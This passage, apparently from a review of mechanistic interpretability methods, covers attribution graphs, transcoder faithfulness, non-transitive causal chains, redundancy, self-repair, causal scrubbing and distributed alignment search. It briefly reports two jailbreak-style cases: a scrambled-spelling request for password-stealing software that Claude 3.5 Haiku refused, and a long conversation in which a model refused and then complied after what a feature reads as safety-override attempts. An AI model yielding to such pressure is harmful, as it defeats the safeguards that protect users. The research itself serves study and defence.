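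Ameisen and colleagues also scored the graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the small model completes with "telephone". The graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so nearly two fifths of the influence in it started at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same (0.78) but the replacement score was only 0.37.

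In a further check on 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in each graph and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between one feature's influence on another and the effect of ablating the first was 0.72, so influence predicts well which interventions will have large effects. However, the comparison ignores the direction of the effects, and the frozen attention patterns guarantee some of the agreement.

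The most demanding check applied the same change to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the results at later layers. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the two models' activations shifted in exactly the same direction. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over further layers, and the size of the effects diverged much more than their direction. Increasing the number of features did not fix this, and the largest transcoders did slightly worse. The evidence is therefore strongest for links between nearby layers, but a chain from the prompt to the answer may span most of the network.

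### Causes that the graph leaves out

If the transcoder has no feature for one step in a chain, that step's contribution appears as an error node, and researchers can't trace the chain back any further. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request, written in scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had activated the refusal features.

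Cross-layer transcoders reduce this risk by merging repeated steps. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with one transcoder per layer contained a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced them with features in layer 1. On a prompt of this type, the average path length fell from 3.7 to 2.3. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can hide real steps. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph showed none of this. If the original model works that way too, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the sequence of causes.

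The graphs also show only active features, so they omit causes that work by suppression. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the features that promote declining are inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing the prompt with one about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name for which they were active.

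The most serious omission is that a graph shows what information an attention head moved between positions but not why the head attended there. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out that an induction head finds that word because it follows an earlier "Aunt". Path patching, an older method, can recover this step, so it explains more of this example than the attribution graph does.

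When the model chooses "(B) 1945" as the year World War II ended, the graph leads from the answer B back to the B in the question, without showing how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues looked outside the graph and found three features that appear to be active on correct options. Interventions showed that these features played a crucial role.

They propose to extend the graphs by dividing up the attention score. Apart from scaling, the score between positions i and j is xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. If the stream at each position is a sum of feature vectors d multiplied by their activations a, the score becomes

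score = Σₛ Σₜ aₛ aₜ (dₛᵀ W_QK dₜ)

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at the position that receives information and one at the position that supplies it. In the Sally example, the important pair would be "this token is Aunt" and "the previous token was Aunt". The number of pairs makes the terms difficult to analyse. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs for a single head and a single pair of positions, and several heads may contribute. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that learning interpretable replacements for the attention layers could make the problem more manageable.

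### Can training favour the wrong circuit?

Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that the problem extends beyond the collapsed Copenhagen path, though that case could be a harmless simplification. They trained cross-layer transcoders on a small model that computes Boolean functions with a known circuit. The transcoders represented multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits, which reproduced the model's behaviour but not how it reached the result.

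The training objective can reward this. Suppose, for example, that layer 1 computes a value m, and layer 2 reads m and writes a copy of it, y. A faithful transcoder would use one feature for each step, but a single layer 1 feature that writes both m and y would reconstruct the outputs equally well. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use grows with tanh(c × decoder norm × activation), where c is a constant. If c, the activation and the decoder norm for each output are all 1, this term is 2 tanh(1) = 1.52 for the two features. The combined feature has a decoder norm of √2, so its term is tanh(√2) = 0.89. Training would favour the combined feature, and the link from m to y would disappear from the graph.

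Setting m to 0 after layer 1 could expose the error, because this removes y in the original model but not in the transcoder's version. Running the model without this intervention would not reveal any difference, no matter how accurately the transcoder reconstructed every layer.

How often this happens in large models is unclear. Lange and colleagues began the work as a one-week research sprint and describe their evidence from real language models as preliminary. They found that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. When they do, at least one circuit must be misleading, but the disagreement doesn't show which. This is a good reason to build both kinds of graph before relying on the number or order of steps in a chain.

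### Swaps with random controls

A successful swap could mean only that changing many features strongly enough will change the answer. Birardi and Paulo (2026) tested this possibility on Google's Gemma-2-2B in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. Their method automatically groups features by how they respond to a few related prompts. In the Dallas graph, it sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, with a replacement score of 0.53. The existing human-labelled version used 21 features in five groups and scored 0.30.

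They took questions about the capitals of the other 49 states, suppressed features from each state's graph and amplified features from the Dallas graph. Unlike Anthropic's experiments, theirs let attention change. As controls, they used the same number of random features in each layer, and the features with the highest influence scores regardless of meaning.

| Features used in the swap | Answers changed to Austin, out of 49 |
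|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 |
| Human-labelled Dallas groups | 38 |
| Highest influence, about 100 features | 6 |
| Random features | 0 |

The random control shows that the swaps did not work merely by disturbing the model. The poor result for high-influence features is more surprising, since pruning retains these features. A feature can contribute a lot to "Austin" on the original prompt without being specific to Austin, and transferring it to another prompt would then not make the model answer "Austin" there. Over all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, the automatic groups redirected 72.8 percent of answers. They also did better than both controls in tests with books, products and paintings.

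These results support the labels more than the chain. For each swap, Birardi and Paulo tried the city, state and capital features separately and in every combination, and counted a success if any of them worked. If amplifying the "Austin" features makes the model say "Austin", that confirms what the features do but doesn't test whether Dallas leads to Texas or Texas to Austin. The researchers also searched for a better strength when the default failed. The random control had the same advantages, but a success rate found this way doesn't show how the features behave at their normal strength.

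*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapted attribution graphs to FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, and had people judge ten of the experiments without knowing which images came from an intervention. With the same number of features, those chosen from a graph corrected a habitual colour more often than the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than features chosen because they were active at the same time. This is direct evidence that the graph's edges contain useful information beyond co-occurrence, at least for that task.

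### Longer conversations

The number of nodes grows with the length of the text, which makes graphs of long conversations hard to read. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) reduced the number by averaging activations over each turn of a conversation and training a sparse autoencoder on the averages. Using Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, they compared these features with ordinary per-token features and with a combination of both.

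To test the edges, they built graphs for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns and took the 40 strongest edges between layers in each. For each edge, they added a vector of length 1 in the source feature's direction at every token of that feature's turn, then measured the change in the target feature's input. They made 36,000 of these interventions across the three types of feature. The effect had the same sign as the edge almost every time, and in at least 95 percent of cases on every graph. The size of the effects also correlated with the edge weights, but less strongly in longer conversations.

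The agreement on direction is not very surprising, because an edge is based on a gradient and the intervention measures the effect of a step in the same direction, which should agree with the gradient if the step is small. The test also covers only the strongest edges. However, the correlation would be imperfect even if the gradients were accurate, because an edge weight includes the source's activation while the added vector always has the same length.

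Replacement and completeness scores rose as the conversation got longer, even though the edge weights became less accurate. A high score means that little of the graph's influence starts at error nodes, but the connections between features can still be wrong.

Der and colleagues also traced a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused a request, then complied, and finally repeated itself. The turn-level graph led from safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons, through a feature for attempts to override safety rules, to repetitive text. The per-token graph led back to features for chemical compounds and JSON, a data format. The turn-level chain makes more sense, but that is weak evidence that it is correct, especially since the researchers assembled it by hand and tested edges only in conversations of up to six turns.

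### Graphs before and after a known edit

Researchers rarely know the true cause of an output in a large model, but they can deliberately change the model and check whether the graph reflects the change. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) did this in Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits several layers at once. For example, they edited the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, then compared the graphs from before and after the edit, using the same cross-layer transcoder for both.

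In the Eiffel Tower case, the largest differences appeared where one would expect them. New features were active in layers 7 to 10 at the last token of the subject, where MEMIT had changed the computation. Others appeared in late layers at the end of the prompt, including one that responds to phrases such as "in Rome, Italy". Features for Paris disappeared from the late layers. Some of the new features concerned the papacy and Roman mythology, so the edit had activated features for more than the name of the city.

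The edit also made the transcoder represent the model less accurately. Over 20 edits, the median replacement score on prompts about the edited fact fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about other subjects. Friedman and Song conclude that error nodes absorbed what the transcoder could no longer represent. Retraining the transcoder on the edited model's activations did not restore the score. The lower score is a useful warning sign, but it also means that the graph is missing part of the new mechanism exactly where the researchers know something changed.

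A raw comparison of the graphs is far too sensitive. Across 500 edits, features active only after the edit made up 94.4 percent of the edited graph, and features active only before it made up 27.2 percent of the original. To filter these features, Friedman and Song measured how much activations changed on prompts about subjects the edit should not affect, and kept only changes larger than 99 percent of the changes on those prompts. The shares fell to 14.0 and 3.2 percent.

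They then tested the selected features in the unedited model on 24 facts. Activating the top 5 percent of the new features raised the new answer by 9.98 logits relative to the average token, compared with 5.90 for an equal number chosen by influence alone. The two selections were about equally effective at suppressing the old answer, lowering it by 42.4 and 41.3 logits. After the filter, influence alone suppressed it more, by 35.3 logits compared with 24.8. Comparing graphs therefore helped to find features that promote the new fact, but was no better than the ordinary influence score at finding the causes of the old one.

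Some of the most prominent new features had no clear connection to any fact. One appeared in 12 of 25 edits on unrelated subjects, at the position and in the layers that MEMIT changes. Friedman and Song think it responds to the editing procedure, and advise discounting features that recur this way.

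## Why valid links can fail to form a valid chain

Testing every link in a causal chain does not show whether the last event depends on the first. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking. But the survival does not depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would have been in no danger. Under Lewis's definition, the boulder is still a cause of the survival, because a chain of dependences connects them.

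The same thing can happen in a calculation. Suppose that A is an input, B = A and C = B − A:

| Intervention | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set B to 0, leave A at 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Set A to 0, hold B at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose changing A changes B, and changing B by itself changes C. Changing A can still leave C unchanged if A also affects C directly and the two effects cancel out. For example, lowering A to 0 might lower C by 1 through B and raise it by 1 directly.

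Some attribution scores would be badly wrong in this case. The influence measure that Ameisen and colleagues use for attribution graphs ignores the sign of each effect, so it would attribute half of C's input to A and half to B. A's total influence would be 0.5 directly plus 0.5 through B, which adds up to 1, the highest possible score, even though A has no overall effect on C.

A chain can also fail when there is only one route from cause to effect. *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to Be Transitive* (Halpern, 2016) discusses a man who plans to set off a bomb by pressing a button with his right hand. A dog bites that hand, so he uses his left. The bite changes how he presses the button, and the explosion depends on his pressing it, but the bite makes no difference to the explosion.

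Zero ablation can lead researchers into this mistake. Suppose that changing the prompt raises a component's value from 1 to 2, and that setting the value to 0 removes the answer. Both links pass their tests, but the second test used a value that changing the prompt never produces. Patching in the component's value from the other prompt avoids the problem.

### Halpern's conditions

A relation is transitive if it always carries over from link to link. Causal dependence is not, so Halpern asks when it carries over anyway. Suppose that X₂ depends on X₁, that X₃ depends on X₂, and that X₃ has the value x₃. Then X₃ depends on X₁ if and only if there are values x₁′, x₂′ and x₃′ such that:

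1. setting X₁ to x₁′ makes X₂ equal x₂′
2. setting X₁ to x₁′ and X₂ to x₂′ makes X₃ equal x₃′
3. x₃′ is different from x₃.

If setting X₁ to x₁′ already makes X₂ equal x₂′, then setting X₂ to x₂′ as well changes nothing. Setting X₁ to x₁′ is therefore enough to give X₃ the value x₃′.

Researchers can check these conditions in a network by changing the first state and observing the last one. For the Dallas chain, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features, and the model named other capitals. This shows that the Dallas features affect the answer, but not that the whole effect passes through the Texas features. To measure any effect that bypasses them, a researcher would change the Dallas features while holding the Texas features at their original values.

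Halpern also gives a pair of conditions that guarantee transitivity without a test of the whole chain:

- for every value that X₂ can take, some value of X₁ produces it
- X₂ lies on every causal path from X₁ to X₃.

The bomb example violates the condition on values, because the man can press the button whether or not he is bitten. The hiker example violates the condition on paths, because the boulder also threatens the hiker directly. The condition on paths holds when a student's grade affects which city she moves to only by determining which university accepts her.

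Mueller argues that Halpern's conditions will seldom hold between small units of a network, such as neurons or attention heads. Many neurons influence B at the same time, so A is unlikely to determine B's value alone. There are also too many paths around B. If B is one of n neurons in the only layer between A and C, there are n paths from A to C, and each additional layer multiplies that number. Three layers of 1,000 neurons would give a billion paths. The exception is a bottleneck, a state through which all of A's influence on C must pass. The entire residual stream at the end of a layer is a bottleneck, but such a large vector is hard to interpret.

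The argument about paths is the stronger of the two. Halpern's conditions keep the rest of the situation fixed, so A does not have to determine B by itself. On a given prompt, any new value of A will lead to some definite value of B. Having many paths removes the guarantee of transitivity, but it doesn't show that A has no effect on C. Activations vary continuously, so the paths will rarely cancel exactly. More likely, A's total effect is much smaller than the separate links suggest, or has the opposite sign.

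### Layers that undo earlier layers

Partial cancellation is common in language models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that each layer adds to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, adjacent layers tended to add vectors pointing in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, but layers further apart did not. If the two vectors have the same length, a similarity of −0.2 means the later layer removes a fifth of what the earlier one added.

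In some directions, the effect was larger than that average, and the later layer cancelled the earlier layer's contribution completely. In a smaller set of directions, it reinforced that contribution. Patrawala and colleagues also found through interventions that the strength of the later layer's correction depends on the strength of the earlier layer's output, so the opposition between the two layers is not a coincidence. The models learn this pattern during training. In OLMo 7B, an open model, there was no consistent sign of it 5 percent of the way through training, but it had begun to appear by 21 percent.

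A feature can have a strong effect on the next layer but very little effect on the model's answer. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, and much of the evidence about circuits comes from that model, so chains in newer models may be less reliable than the evidence suggests.

### How a succession feature arises

Non-transitivity can also make a circuit search miss the causes of an important intermediate state it has found, if the search keeps only components with a large effect on the output. Mueller shows this with a circuit that Marks and colleagues (2024) found in Pythia-70M, using features from sparse autoencoders. When a text contains items numbered 1, 2 and 3, the model predicts "4". The circuit had two mechanisms, one that copies earlier parts of a list and one that promotes the next item in a sequence. A feature in the layer 3 attention output was central to the second mechanism, but it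 had no incoming edges, so the circuit did not explain how the model gets from the numbers in the text to this "succession" feature.

Mueller repeated the search with the same method but replaced the output measure, a difference between two logits, with the activation of the succession feature. This produced a new circuit with two chains leading to the feature:

| Layer | Number chain | Comma chain |
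|---|---|---|
| 0 | Specific numbers | All commas |
| 1 | Sequences of numbers in any order | Commas in lists of numbers |
| 2 | Increasing sequences | Commas and items in comma-separated lists of numbers |

The new circuit supports the succession label but narrows it, because the feature responds mainly to numbers rather than to ordered lists in general. But this is a single case with hand-labelled features. The search also found features for numbers in a particular citation format, which was common in the texts used. Mueller suspects that these features reflect those texts more than how the model continues sequences.

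These results show a trade-off. An explanation limited to components with a clear effect on the output will be short, but it may omit the causes of some of the states it includes. Adding everything that affects any of those states will show how they arise, but the explanation may become too large to understand.

Mueller's advice depends on the explanation's purpose. A short explanation may be enough for editing or pruning a model, but predicting its behaviour on new kinds of text requires at least some of the earlier steps. To limit the number of steps, Mueller recommends searching on more varied texts and then testing the circuit on texts that differ from them in controlled ways. This should remove components that matter only for one format, such as the citation features. Mueller also recommends reading each edge as a claim about the two states it connects, and assuming nothing about states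 further apart.

### Overdetermination

Redundant causes create the opposite problem, in which the input affects the output but the links in between fail their tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a network where X is 0 or 1, A and B are both copies of X, and

Y = A OR B

When X is 1, A, B and Y are also 1. Removing either A or B leaves Y at 1 because the other is still active, but removing both lowers Y to 0. A researcher who tested one component at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Y is overdetermined, which means that several causes are each enough to produce it.

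A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both give the right output for every X, so circuit faithfulness can't distinguish between them. Choosing the smallest circuit that works can't either, because the two are the same size.

Intervening in the other direction does distinguish these circuits. When X is 0, setting A to 1 raises Y to 1, but Y would stay at 0 if the circuit contained only B. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result.

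Real components can hide each other's effects without being exact copies. Suppose two neurons each add 4 to the input of a logistic function, which levels off as it approaches 1. With both neurons active, the output is 0.9997. Removing one lowers it to 0.982, a drop of about 0.018, but removing both lowers it to 0.5, a drop about 14 times the sum of the two separate drops.

Components with different roles can also look redundant if the test prompts are too similar. In Mueller's example, one component detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both promote the names of countries. Removing either component might change little on questions that contain both kinds of term, but questions with only one kind would reveal the difference.

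It is unclear how often this happens in large models. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although other forms of redundancy were well documented. When several components promote the same answer, their contributions often add up, so removing any one has a measurable effect.

### Preemption

In preemption, one cause produces the effect while a backup stays inactive, ready to act if the first cause is missing. The second assassin in the earlier example is a backup of this kind. The network can be changed to work the same way by making B active only when X is 1 and A is 0. With X at 1, the two versions compare as follows:

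| Intervention | Y with two active causes | Y with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 1 | 1 |
| Remove B | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A, hold B at its original value | 1 | 0 |

The two networks give the same output in each of the first four rows, so no combination of ablations can distinguish them by their outputs. The last row distinguishes them because holding B at its original value prevents the backup from switching on. Recording B would also work, since removing A changes B from 0 to 1 only in the network with a backup.

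Mueller writes that in a case of preemption, ordinary ablation would find the active cause and miss the backup. But if the backup is perfect, like the one in the table, ablation misses the active cause too.

### Self-repair in language models

The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit are an example of preemption. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They then measured how much each later layer's direct contribution to the top answer's logit changed.

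In two examples, ablating an attention layer caused a later attention layer to contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the hydra effect. Across all the prompts, when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70 percent of the lost logit. Ablating such a layer would therefore lower the logit by only about 30 percent of the layer's direct contribution.

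Not all of this compensation comes from backups. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers often lower the logit of the top answer, and lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the answer is missing. Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to a logit and an MLP layer responds by subtracting 6, for a net contribution of 4. Without the attention layer, the MLP layer subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 4 instead of 10. By the usual measure, this counts as repairing 60 percent of the damage, but no component has taken over the attention layer's work. The structure is closer to C = B − A than to preemption.

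In the study, the compensation at layer 23 of 32 explained 92 percent of the variation in how later layers changed. This figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the loss it restored. Almost all of the response at that layer came from MLP layers that were subtracting less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as

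self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The researchers found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but it was rarely complete. It also varied widely from one token to the next, and for some tokens the model did better without the head, so an average can't correct the result of a single ablation.

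Perhaps 30 percent of the self-repair came from normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model calculates logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything else in the stream. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then for a head with no other components after it,

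change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

For example, if a logit is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 percent change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Among the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the ratio was above 1 for 91 percent with resample ablation and for all with zero ablation.

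Self-repair therefore has at least three sources: backups, reduced suppression and rescaling. Only backups are a case of preemption. The total amount of self-repair shows how far a simple ablation can underestimate a component's importance, but it is a poor estimate of how much redundancy the model contains.

### Testing components together

The most direct remedy is to intervene on several components at once, but there are too many combinations to test them all. Even in GPT-2 small, the 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three, and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of any size.

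Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. It works reasonably well for imperfect backups, because the active cause still has some effect, and the backup's effect becomes detectable once that cause is removed. In the OR network, however, A and B each have an individual effect of 0, so a greedy search would find the pair only by chance among thousands of other components that also score 0.

Mueller also suggests activating inactive components as well as removing active ones. In the OR network, this finds both causes with one run each, and the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of components. But the results can be misleading. In the network with a backup, setting B to 1 when X is 0 raises Y to 1, although B plays no part in the ordinary run with X at 1. The intervention shows that B can cause the output, but researchers still need to check whether B was active on the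 prompt they want to explain.

In both toy networks, researchers already know which components to test. *The Dead Salmons* points out that redundant routes in a large network may be active only in certain contexts, and that finding interventions that separate them is an unsolved problem. Mueller proposes developing methods on small models with overdetermination and preemption built in, so that researchers can check results against the known causes.

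### Definitions of actual causation

An alternative is to change what counts as a cause. Computer scientists and philosophers use "actual causation" for the question of what caused a particular event, rather than what tends to cause events of that kind. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, defined it so that an effect need not depend on its cause in the ordinary sense, as long as it does when certain other variables are held fixed. In Halpern's 2015 version, researchers can fix those variables only at the values they actually had.

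| Possible cause | Does the effect depend on it? | Is it an actual cause (2015 version)? |
|---|---|---|
| A, with B as a backup | No | Yes |
| A, with B also active | No | Only jointly with B |
| A, where C = B − A | No | Yes |
| The boulder | No | No |

The definition handles preemption well, because holding the backup at 0 makes the output depend on A, as in the last row of the earlier table. For the OR network, the cause under this definition is A and B together. But the definition gives different results for the two examples of non-transitivity. In one, A = 1 is an actual cause of C = 0, because changing A changes C when B is held at 1. In the other, the boulder does not cause the hiker's survival, because a hiker who ducks when there is no boulder survives anyway.

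Whether one event counts as a cause of another also depends on which variables the causal model includes. Halpern and Pearl discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. A model that records only the throws and the breakage cannot distinguish a case where both rocks hit together from one where Suzy's hits first. *Causes and Explanations* therefore adds variables for what happens between the throws and the breakage. Researchers can record every activation in a neural network, but they still have to decide which activations to treat as variables.

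These definitions are not settled. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) objects that Halpern and Pearl made an earlier version more complicated to fit particular examples, without arguing that its conditions capture what it means for a cause to be sufficient. The paper describes the 2015 version as much simpler.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that actual causation may help decide whether the ablated layer or the layers that compensate for it deserve credit for an output. Applying it in full would take a lot of computation, because any set of other components might be the right one to hold fixed. For a single head in the 26-head indirect-object circuit, there are 2²⁵ such sets, or about 34 million. Holding everything after the ablated component at its original value takes only one run and stops later layers from compensating, but it also blocks every effect the component normally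 has through those layers.

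## Testing a complete causal hypothesis

Because links that pass separate tests may not form a valid chain, some researchers test a whole explanation at once. They start with an algorithm that the network might be using and predict how interventions on the network should affect its output. In causal scrubbing, they make changes that should preserve the output, while in causal abstraction they make changes that should produce a particular new one.

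### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) requires a hypothesis with three parts: a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph of the proposed algorithm, and a list matching each step of the algorithm to a part of the network. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) illustrates, if a component only detects whether a number is even, replacing its activation with the one from another even number should not change the output.

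With more components, researchers make many such replacements in the same run. Suppose a network takes three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first is above 3, B checks whether the second is above 3, and D checks whether at least one of them is. The third number and component C play no part. To scrub the run on (5, 6, 7), a researcher works backwards from the output:

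1. D is true for (5, 6, 7), so pick another input for which D is true, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. For (8, 0, 4), A is true and B is false. Pick a new input for which A is true, such as (9, 2, 1), and another for which B is false, such as (1, 2, 6).
3. Calculate A from the 9 and B from the 2 in (1, 2, 6), taking the numbers that shouldn't matter to each from random inputs.
4. Take C's activation from a random input too.
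5. Calculate D and the output from these values.

The researcher repeats this for many inputs and compares the network's average loss, a measure of its error, with the normal loss:

performance recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_normal)

Here L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. A value of 1 means that the replacements did no harm.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced, as "(())" is and "())(" is not. The basic hypothesis was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the sequence starts with "(" and has equal numbers of "(" and ")". The third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Two further claims described where the heads get this information:

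| Hypothesis | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Three heads, with sources for the first two | 88% |
| Three heads, with a source for the third | 84% |
| Three heads, with sources for all of them | 72% |

The full hypothesis is therefore roughly right but misses some routes or misdescribes some of the features. The scores don't show that it is worse than the other two, because a more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements. In this case, a single run combined activations from up to 51 inputs. The least detailed hypothesis, that the whole network calculates the answer from the whole input, would score 100 percent without explaining anything.

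A high score can also hide mistakes. Scrubbing tests only which inputs a component treats as equivalent, not what value it calculates from them. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses an example in which a component calculates 1/x but the hypothesis is that it calculates x. Inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x, so every permitted replacement leaves the output unchanged. Scrubbing also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. And if a hypothesis omits some components that contribute to the correct answer and others that work against it, scrubbing disables both, and the effects can offset each other.

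The method also takes a lot of computation. Each path through the network can need its own input, and as Conmy and colleagues point out, the number of paths grows exponentially in a branching graph. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that he still considered it the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. He thought researchers seldom used it partly because it made their explanations look bad, and in his view they were unimpressive. Others have had more success with it on very small models.

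### Adding three numbers

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive test of this kind and causal abstraction as the strictest. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the general theory.

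The Stanford AI Lab explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. Under the hypothesis, the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum S₁, keeps the third number separately as w, and then adds S₁ and w. The researchers suspect that a hidden unit, L₃, represents S₁. They test this as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on the base input [1, 3, 5]. S₁ is 4 and the output is 9.
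2. Run it on the source input [4, 5, 6]. S₁ is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Return to the base input, but replace S₁ with 9. The algorithm's output is now 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on the base input, with L₃ set to its activation on the source input, and check whether the output is 14.

This kind of swap, an interchange intervention, is the same operation as activation patching. The difference is that the algorithm predicts an exact answer, which here is neither the base answer nor the source answer. Other roles for L₃ would usually give other results:

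| What L₃ represents | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |
| The first number | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| The sum of the first two | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| The sum of the last two | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| The sum of all three | 15 |

Two of these roles lead to 12, so a single pair of inputs can't always identify the variable. Researchers therefore use many pairs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

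IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer) / (all swaps)

A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still have a low IIA, because it may use a different algorithm. In the adding example, a network that first adds the last two numbers would never make a mistake, but no part of it would behave like S₁.

### Distributed alignment search

The hidden unit L₃ was a convenient place to look, but a network may spread a variable over many neurons. Suppose the adding network has two neurons with these activations:

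n₁ = 2S₁ + w

n₂ = S₁ − 2w

The output is (3n₁ − n₂)/5, which equals S₁ + w. The neurons (n₁, n₂) have the values (13, −6) on the base input and (24, −3) on the source input. Replacing only n₁ in the base run with its source value gives an output of 15.6, and replacing only n₂ gives 8.4. Neither output matches the predicted 14, although the network represents S₁.

S₁ lies along the direction (2, 1), because 2n₁ + n₂ = 5S₁. Researchers can swap the activation along that direction alone:

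h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

Here h is the vector of activations and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. The formula changes the neurons from (13, −6) to (23, −1), and the output is (69 + 1)/5 = 14.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions. Researchers choose a layer of the network and a variable in the algorithm, then calculate the answer the algorithm gives after each swap. They start with a random direction, make the same swaps in the network, and use gradient descent to adjust the direction until the network's answers match the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed. They then measure the IIA on pairs of inputs not used for training.

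When there are several variables, DAS learns a rotation of the whole activation space and assigns some of the new axes to each variable. More generally, researchers can use any reversible function, called an alignment map, to convert the activations into new coordinates. They then swap some of the coordinates and convert the result back into activations.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) used DAS on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small to look for the signal that carries the repeated name's position, first or second, to the name mover heads. Swapping one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 made the model choose the wrong name 74.8 percent of the time. Replacing the entire stream there did so only 54.8 percent of the time.

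### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues also found that DAS can produce a working direction in a place the model does not normally use. Their toy network takes a number x, sets three hidden units to (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Unit h₃ carries x to the output. Unit h₁ also holds x but is not connected to the output, and h₂ is connected but is always 0.

Suppose the base input is x = 1, the source is x = 5, and we swap along the direction (1, 1, 0). The swap takes the difference in h₁ between the two inputs and adds half of it to h₁ and half to h₂. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h₃ instead would also give 5. A researcher who saw only the outputs might conclude that h₁ and h₂ together represent x, although they contribute nothing to the answer in ordinary runs.

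A transformer's MLP layers have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each one calculates 3,072 activations and compresses them into a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to be unimportant for the task. They then removed the disconnected part of the learned direction and patched along the rest. They measured how much of the correct name's lead in logits each patch removed, and how often the model switched to the other name:

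| Patched activation | Lead removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
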